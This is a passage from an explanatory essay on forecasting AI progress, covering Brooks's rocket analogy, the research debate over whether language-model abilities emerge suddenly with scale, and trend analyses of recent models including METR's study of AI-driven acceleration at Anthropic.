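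In his version, the early decades of AI research produced the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, then provided an engine light enough for powered flight. Brooks expects this to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, which transformed war, trade and travel. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the moon, which takes a rocket that works on different principles, not a better aeroplane. He expects human-level AI to need a similar invention, and says that a hundred more years of improving present methods would not be enough.

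Nobody knows how hard that invention will be. Brooks compares this to not knowing the strength of a planet's gravity, and the mathematics of rockets shows how much that could matter. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass at launch to its mass when the fuel is gone. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh about 10.5 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out.

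If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, the speed needed would roughly double, and the ratio would rise to 10.5², or about 110. At four times the width, the ratio would be about 12,000. Brooks thinks today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit from the planet twice as wide, and that chemical rockets might never do so from the larger one. The inhabitants could make the same stone tools and aeroplanes as we did and still be unable to leave.

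Brooks's analogy is a good answer to the strong conclusion because it shows how a limit can depend on a fact that earlier progress doesn't reveal, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a limit. Brooks acknowledges that he held his beliefs first and then found an analogy to fit them. The analogy also gives no way to measure altitude, such as how high a system would have flown if it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to say what result would show that Brooks was wrong.

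The history of flight is also less discouraging than he suggests. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, only 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Aircraft manufacturers later built the Apollo command module and the lunar lander. Aeroplanes didn't fly to the moon, but the aircraft industry trained engineers and developed materials that the moon programme used. Large language models could likewise help produce their successors even if they are the wrong design for human-level intelligence.

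The two moon analogies are compatible, because one is about toolmakers and the other is about tools. People reached the moon by repeatedly replacing their methods, not just by getting better at flaking stone. If an AI system is only a tool, it may be limited by its design until people invent a better one. If AI can do the research that produces a better design, it is more like the toolmaker, and the limits of the present design matter much less. Which analogy fits therefore depends on how much of AI research AI can do.

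### Experts' forecasts about space

Experts who knew far more than the Stone Age observer also misjudged space travel. In February 1957, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest said that a manned voyage to the moon and back would never happen "regardless of all future advances". He knew technical progress firsthand, having invented the Audion, the vacuum tube that made it possible to amplify radio signals. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite eight months later, and people landed on the moon 12 years after that. De Forest was right that the voyage was far beyond the technology of 1957, but he wrongly treated that as a limit on all later technology.

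Others expected too much. In 1959, the United States Army planned a moon base for 12 soldiers by the end of 1966. In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published forecasts by a panel of experts, whose median estimate for a permanent moon base was the early 1980s. The airline Pan Am's waiting list for commercial flights to the moon had about 93,000 names by 1971, but nobody has walked on the moon since December 1972.

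A moon base was physically possible, but the United States had less reason to pay for one after it won the race to the moon. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to under 1% by the mid-1970s. People who predicted a base had extended a trend in what engineers could do without asking how long governments would fund it. Forecasts that extend AI's recent progress similarly assume that investors will keep funding it.

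## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up

AI researchers can train the same kind of model at different sizes and see when each ability appears. In 2022, a group led by Jason Wei at Google reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. If that is right, language models have critical thresholds of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. Critics replied that the suddenness came from how the abilities were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the matter as contested, though researchers now have much better evidence than they did at first.

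### Abilities that small models seemed to lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

They gathered published results for several families of language models and plotted each model's score against its training compute. Many of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the model's input contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. On an emergent task, every model below a certain size does about as well as guessing, and larger ones do much better. The table gives some of the scales at which abilities first appeared.

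| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

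Arithmetic is the best-known case of an ability that seems to appear suddenly as models are scaled up. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

A model's failure on a test may reflect its scale rather than a limit of its design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test when given one example. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be to blame and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

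Some techniques also helped only large models. Getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers only if it had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Further training on written instructions harmed the performance of models with eight billion parameters or fewer and improved that of much larger ones, although other researchers soon achieved the improvement in smaller models of a different design.

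Wei and colleagues accept that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data can lower it. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, needed 280 billion parameters to beat chance on exam questions, while the company's later Chinchilla model did so with 70 billion and a similar amount of compute. So any critical number of parameters would depend on how the model is trained.

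Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection. On six of the emergent tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where their scores were still flat. They thought this only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick the right category.

### The ten-token answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, regardless of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

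| Chance of getting each token right | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct tokens | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Completely correct answers | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The model gets a little better each time in the middle row, but it goes from almost useless to reliable in the bottom row, even though nothing about the model has changed abruptly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use this arithmetic to explain apparent jumps in ability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (c/N)ᵃ, where c and a are positive constants. The chance of a correct token is then exp(−(c/N)ᵃ), and if tokens are independent, the chance of getting all m right is exp(−m(c/N)ᵃ). They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens aren't really independent, but the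 formula still gives curves much like the published ones.

The curve even fits the GPT-3 addition scores fairly well. If its constants are set to match the two smaller models' scores of 1% and 8%, it reaches 72% at 175 billion parameters, where the actual score was 80%. This is a loose check, because the curve would reach 81% if the lowest score were really 0.5%, and 63% if it were 1.5%. But it shows that a jump from 8% to 80% can lie on a smooth curve when the larger model is 13 times the size of the smaller one and nobody has tested a size in between.

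### How Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with model size.

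They also generated many more test questions, because a short test can't measure very low accuracy. If a model gets each digit right 30% of the time, it gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero nearly four times out of five, even though it is over 200 times as likely to answer correctly as someone typing random digits. With the longer test, even the smallest models scored above chance.

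Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. Wei had listed its emergent abilities by hand, and over 92% of them appeared under two scoring methods, an exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice mark of one or zero. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those methods, because if most did, most emergent abilities would probably appear under them anyway. A direct test is more convincing. They took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

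"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that produced jumps on purpose. The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if the error was below a cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild photographs suddenly. This proves that scoring alone can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that scoring created any particular jump in language models.

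Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes a narrower claim, that some of the emergent abilities already reported appear to be mirages. It explicitly leaves open that language models can have such abilities.

### Whether the jump matters anyway

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The bottom row of the ten-token table is therefore the one that matters to users. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why that row rises steeply, but users still see the steep rise.

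A graded score can also misrepresent how close an answer is. If the right answer is 2000, a score that counts correct digits gives 9000 three out of four and 1999 zero, even though 9000 is off by 7,000 and 1999 is off by 1.

The jump in fully correct answers therefore marks the point at which a model becomes useful, like the point at which an unfinished word processor becomes worth buying. It doesn't require a sudden change in how the model works. A longer answer needs higher accuracy at each step to be correct, so models master long tasks later than short ones. This applies less to models that can find and correct their own mistakes, because one wrong token no longer ruins the answer.

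Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the scoring argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) gives one reason for their doubt. Only some scores register a new capability, so neither a jump nor a smooth line proves much. On this view, the only real test is to look inside the network to see what it has learned.

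### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

The strongest reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that uses test scores came a year later from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, and tested the three main ones repeatedly during training.

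Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. At that loss, a typical probability for the correct next token is about 11%.

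Those four sets were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. They cover only two kinds of task, each in two languages, so their agreement on 2.2 is weaker evidence than four separate cases would be. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because reading-comprehension questions in a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four sets are harder.

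To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. The flat stretch and the turning point remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did fall before the turning point, but Du and colleagues explain that this doesn't show learning. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model is no better at identifying the correct option, only less confident. The Brier score didn't fall below 0.75 until the loss reached about 2.2.

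This is good evidence of a real turning point, but a mild one, because scores rose gradually after it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer the abilities of another company's model from its loss. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further turning points at larger scales.

Du and colleagues' result also explains why the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's abilities. In their account, abilities depend on how far training has lowered the loss, and adding parameters is only one way to lower it. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta trained it on more and better text.

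### Circuits that form during training

Researchers can also follow a single model through its training and look for sudden changes inside it. A circuit is a group of components in a network that together carry out a recognisable operation. The most studied circuit in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If an article has mentioned Marie Curie and the word "Marie" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Marie" and raises the probability of "Curie".

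*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as its induction heads formed. After the change, earlier text improved the model's predictions much more. It had lowered the loss by less than 0.15 and now lowered it by about 0.4, which means it went from multiplying the probability of the right token by at most 1.16 to multiplying it by 1.5.

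The circuit needs two components in different layers, which explains why one-layer models never made the change. One component marks each token with the token that came before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Each is of little use for this purpose without the other, so the sudden gain is a small example of an ability that appears only when several parts are all in place.

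Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to write Shakespeare one letter at a time and tracked how long its words were, how many were correct and how varied they were. At one point early in training, several of these measures shifted together as the model began to write real words instead of random fragments, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

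This is weak evidence because it comes from one tiny model. The scoring objection also applies, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is correct. Steady improvement on individual letters could therefore produce a steep rise in the number of correct words.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Training begins with random parameter values. A number called the random seed determines these values and often the order in which the model sees its training text. Most developers train a large model only once, so they can't tell how much its abilities depend on the seed.

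Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random seeds. On several tasks, including multiple-choice questions and tests of grammar, the runs split into two groups, those that mastered the task and those that failed. Larger models succeeded more often. The split remained when the researchers used a graded measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it.

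A jump can then appear at different model sizes. In a hypothetical example, a run that masters the task scores 90% and one that fails scores 10%.

| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run masters the task | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 14% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Scores of developer A, one run per size | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
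| Scores of developer B, one run per size | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Developer A would report a threshold at size 4 and developer B at size 8, although both used the same method. The average over many runs has no jump. The gradual and threshold views are both partly right, since the chance of success rises smoothly but the change within each run is abrupt.

Zhao and colleagues found a possible threshold that most developers would miss. At a certain model size, the results of different training runs may split abruptly from one group into two. But this happens at a size well below the one where most runs succeed, so a developer with one run per size would probably notice the new ability only in a larger model.

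*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting value by about one ten-billionth affected a training run as much as choosing all the starting values again.

### What changes inside the Pythia models

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University described a mechanism they had found for some of these random jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had saved copies at many points in training. They used models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten random seeds for each.

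In one task, the model is given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. The time it took to learn varied a good deal between seeds, but larger models learned earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues tracked a graded measure, the probability the model gave to the right token. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Through most of training, the copies are 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so the rise took less than about 1% of the run. It may look smoother if copies are saved more often.

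The researchers traced the change to attention. Language models of this kind contain many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much the token affects the next prediction. Before the jump, the important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated it on the previous token and others on the token to copy.

To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy without the ability and replaced only its attention patterns with those of the first copy that had it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads produced most of the missing ability. They got similar results on three more tasks, one of which required the model to work out from a sentence who had received something.

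An artificial task shows why such patterns can be hard to find gradually. The model receives 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Each output digit depends on three particular input digits, and it is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. There are 560 possible sets of three. A model that has found only two of the right digits is still correct half the time, no more often than if it had found none. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time it found another pattern. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

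Here the abrupt change in performance comes from the task itself, and scoring it differently would not remove it. With 32 input digits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input digit or on all of them, the cases with the fewest possible patterns. Adding attention heads helped, probably because each one gives the model another chance to find the pattern.

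MLP-Mixer, a different design, learned the 16-digit task about ten times as fast but did worse on another artificial task. Which tasks are hard therefore depends on a model's design as well as its size, and no one could have learned this only by making the original models larger.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 how the loss could fall smoothly even if abilities appear suddenly. On their account, a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each quite suddenly, and the loss is an average over all of them. Baherwani and colleagues think their own results support this explanation.

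Suppose a model learns skills in order of usefulness, and the second skill removes a quarter as much of the avoidable loss as the first, the third a ninth as much, and so on. Once the model has learned a few dozen skills, each doubling of their number cuts the remaining avoidable loss almost exactly in half, which is the kind of regular decline a scaling law describes. The hundredth skill removes only about 0.006% of the initial avoidable loss, far too little to see on a chart, but someone who needs that skill would notice it immediately.

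A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with abrupt learning, so it doesn't prove that abilities improve gradually. Baherwani and colleagues describe a method by Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues that finds sudden breakthroughs within smooth loss curves.

Averages can mislead in the other direction too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a test that mixes easy and hard questions can show an apparent threshold that disappears when someone scores the groups separately. It recommends several checks before anyone calls an ability emergent:

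- use a graded score where possible
- separate questions by difficulty
- vary the wording of the prompts and remove the solved examples
- look for a change inside the model that comes before the visible jump

GPT-3's arithmetic fails the first check. Du and colleagues' exam results pass it but don't identify an internal change. The Pythia results pass it and identify such a change, but only for a handful of very simple tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reaches a similar conclusion about the wider research. The choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and nobody yet has a general way to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

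### Whether "emergence" is the right word

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that AI researchers use "emergence" too loosely. They say that in physics and biology, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules. Under this definition, emergence need not be sudden or surprising.

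By this standard, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program may start working only when a programmer adds the last missing part, but Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't call that emergent. A better candidate for emergence is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues still find the evidence incomplete, because later work suggested that the representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

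They also question the comparison with water that freezes or boils. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" covers millions of interacting parameters and a huge variety of text. They say researchers haven't yet shown that a jump in scores goes with a general reorganisation of the network. According to Krakauer and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti and two colleagues of around 100 papers, found no agreed standard for emergence, and most of the papers simply treat it as the abrupt appearance of an ability.

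Havlík disagrees with the conclusion. He thinks language models' abilities are emergent in the full sense, because they arise from many simple parts working together and nobody can derive them from what each part does. But he also rejects definitions of emergence based on surprise. If developers had only ever trained large models, he points out, nobody would have seen the abilities appear with scale, and the abilities would still have needed an explanation. So the two sides disagree about whether to call the abilities emergent, but they agree that the evidence has to come from inside the models.

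For forecasting, the cause of a jump matters more than what the jump is called. A jump that comes from how a task is scored should be easier to anticipate than one that depends on a chance discovery during training.

### From small models to the largest

The experiments on small models show three things that also hold for large ones. Particular abilities can improve suddenly even when the loss falls steadily. An all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look like a jump. And with only one training run at each size, researchers can't tell whether a jump came from the size or from chance.

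The locations of the thresholds don't carry over to much larger models. The largest Pythia model in the seed experiments had 410 million parameters, and the unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is over 4,000 times that. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Nobody is likely to train a leading model ten times from different seeds to find out, because training one even once is so expensive.

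Some of the known transitions also happen too early in training to explain a difference between two finished models. Induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens. Du and colleagues trained their larger models on at least 2.5 trillion tokens, so a transition that early would be over within the first 0.2% of training. Two successive commercial models would both have gone through it long before release.

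In the Pythia experiments, chance mattered most for abilities near the limit of what models of a given size could learn, since every model at the two largest sizes learned to continue the number sequence. If the same is true of leading models, chance would affect their hardest abilities but not their basic ones. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it at that scale.

Complex abilities may also improve differently from simple ones. Managing a software project draws on thousands of skills. If a model can make up for a missing skill with others, many small sudden gains would average out into steady progress, as they do in the loss. But if the project fails whenever one essential skill is missing, performance would jump when the model gains the last of those skills. Real projects probably require some skills that a model can make up for and some that it can't.

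Finally, the Pythia models learned only by predicting text, while leading models also go on to practice programming and mathematics problems. A model learns very little from this practice if it almost never succeeds, but it can improve quickly once it succeeds now and then. This could make abilities appear more suddenly than they do when a model only predicts text, but the experiments on small models can't show whether it does.

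## Whether recent models have jumped ahead of the trend

Since late 2024, the best public models have stayed within about two months of a straight-line trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The most likely exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was about five months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index.

### The trend on Epoch's index

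Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of models that had the highest score on the day they came out. One covers ten ordinary language models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The other covers 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14.

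| Model | Release | Score | Reasoning line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |

A trend line always passes fairly close to the points it was fitted to, so most of these small differences prove little. Astra is the fairest test, because Epoch fitted the line to data from before its release. Astra was about six weeks ahead of that line.

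A modest jump could go undetected in the index. Most recent scores have a margin of error of two to three points. For a record-setting model released in late November 2026, Epoch's method gives a central forecast of 168.6 and a 90% range from 165.0 to 174.7. A model would have to be about five months ahead of the trend line to score above that range.

The clearest jump in this record came two years ago, when o1 was released and scored more than eight points above the line for ordinary models, which then stood at 134.3. At 6 points a year, that is well over a year of progress. The models that followed also improved more than twice as fast as before, so the arrival of reasoning models brought both a jump and an acceleration. The change would have been hard to recognise at first, because o1-mini, released three months before o1, was four points above the older line but still within its 90% range.

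Epoch sorted the models into two groups afterwards and, for simplicity, counted every model since GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which may make the break look cleaner than it was. But *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an earlier Epoch report, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models.

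This is the best example so far of what Yudkowsky and Soares call a missing component. Developers added a new kind of training and progress sped up, but it then settled at a new steady rate, at least on this index, instead of continuing to accelerate.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses both internal and public tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. In the technical report it published with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models up to Opus 4.6 and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos and was only 1 point above the line.

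Anthropic also fitted a trend line whose slope could change at a chosen model, to estimate how much its progress had sped up. The estimate depends heavily on which model it chose.

| Where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The closer the bend in the trend is placed to Mythos, the one unusual model, the larger the speed-up appears, even though the model's score hasn't changed. Mythos came out 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6. An excess of 5.8 points adds about 16 points a year to the old rate if it is spread over 134 days, and about 35 if it is spread over 61. Anthropic's fitted figures differ from these rough ones, but they diverge from each other for the same reason.

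The higher figure, 67.4 points a year, was never a plausible forecast. If AECI points are about the same size as Epoch's, models improving at that rate would gain as much in about seven months as they did from GPT-4 to Astra.

A change in model size could explain why Mythos stood out and Opus 4.7 didn't. Leaks suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. Moving up a size would raise Anthropic's best score once without changing the trend for Opus models. Anthropic credited human research for the gain but gave no details. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts that AI's help made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the gain. Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos to have helped much with its development, so it can't show whether Mythos later sped up the company's work.

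Epoch's data make the jump look smaller. They don't include Mythos Preview, but they do include Fable 5, a closely related model. If Mythos Preview had scored the same as Fable 5, it would have been about three points above Epoch's line in April, or two and a half months ahead. Ramez Naam also found a smaller jump when he used Claude to convert the Mythos score to Epoch's scale. However, at least one older score in his chart doesn't match Epoch's, so the conversion may be unreliable.

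Part of Anthropic's rise was catching up with its rivals. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.5 was over four points below the trend line for the best models from any company, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below. Fable 5 was half a point above it. A company that moves from behind the leaders to slightly ahead of them improves faster than the field, even if the field keeps its old pace.

The choice of end date matters as much as the choice of bend. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose at 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. The company had released nothing with a higher score by the end of August, so its average rate since Opus 4.5 had fallen to 16. Compared with the 14 points a year that Anthropic had averaged since mid-2024, the rate up to Fable 5 suggests a large acceleration, but the rate up to the end of August suggests almost none.

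Mythos stood out more in computer security than in general ability. It was about seven months ahead of the trend on a separate Epoch index of cyber skills. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported results above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. A jump in one field can barely show in an index that averages many fields.

### METR's study of Anthropic

More models were needed to tell whether Mythos was a single jump or the start of faster progress, and the newest ones were inside Anthropic. The company invited METR to examine its records. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the work to August 12 through October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's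 models for free.

Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and data on its staff's work. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Some sensitive topics were off limits in the interviews, and Anthropic refused a few of METR's data requests.

METR published its findings on November 5. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) meant that Anthropic's models had gained as much in the past year as in the previous two years. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

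The estimate also depends on choices that the statistical interval doesn't cover. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4 times. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Some of the difference may also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

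METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. METR added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

### Why public and internal models tell different stories

Results from public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, because only later models at least as strong as Mythos can show whether capabilities jumped once or began improving faster. Many of Anthropic's releases after Mythos were smaller models, which show little about how fast its best models were improving.

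METR could also use three newer models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, these models should have improved from its level at the old rate. Zvi reads METR's chart as showing that they improved faster. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up had already grown from at least 1.5 times in its September report on Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. With the newest internal models, it rose to METR's figure of 1.9 times.

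Analysts can exaggerate a speed-up if they date unreleased models by the end of training but earlier models by their release. If models are usually released two months after training ends, this mistake would add between two and five points. At 1.9 times a rate of 14 points a year, scores rise about 27 points in a year, so a dating error of this size could explain only a small part of the result.

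The internal models are therefore good evidence against a single jump, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence because Anthropic redacted it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement makes it less likely that METR misread what it saw, but it doesn't replace an outside check because he had seen the same private data.

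### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic now makes 1.9 units of progress in the time it used to make 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would make about 1.2 units without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

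The 80% figure is a judgement, because nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI and compare the results. In February 2026, the median researcher at the company said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate was four times. By October, users of the best internal model estimated around 12 times, about double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

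METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit. METR's February progress report (2026) says that AI models from early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source developers down.

Newer models seem to speed developers up, but METR's method of measuring this has become unreliable. It compares work done with and without AI, and some developers now keep certain work out of the study or refuse to take part. If they leave out the work AI helps with most, the measured benefit will be too small.

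Even an accurate survey of researchers wouldn't show how fast Anthropic's models are improving, because progress also depends on compute and on experiments that take time to run. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. It recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. Those changes would improve the survey, but they wouldn't show how individual productivity translates into better models.

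People disagree widely about how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that making researchers four times as fast would speed up progress about 1.75 times. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. For a rough comparison, suppose progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power. Greenblatt's figures imply a power of about 0.40 and Anthropic's about 0.19. A 12-fold gain would then speed up progress 2.7 times on Greenblatt's figures and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between the two, so the surveys are compatible with it but can't confirm it.

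The amount of code produced is a less subjective measure, though coding is only part of the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code into its systems per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models. Under all of them, AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

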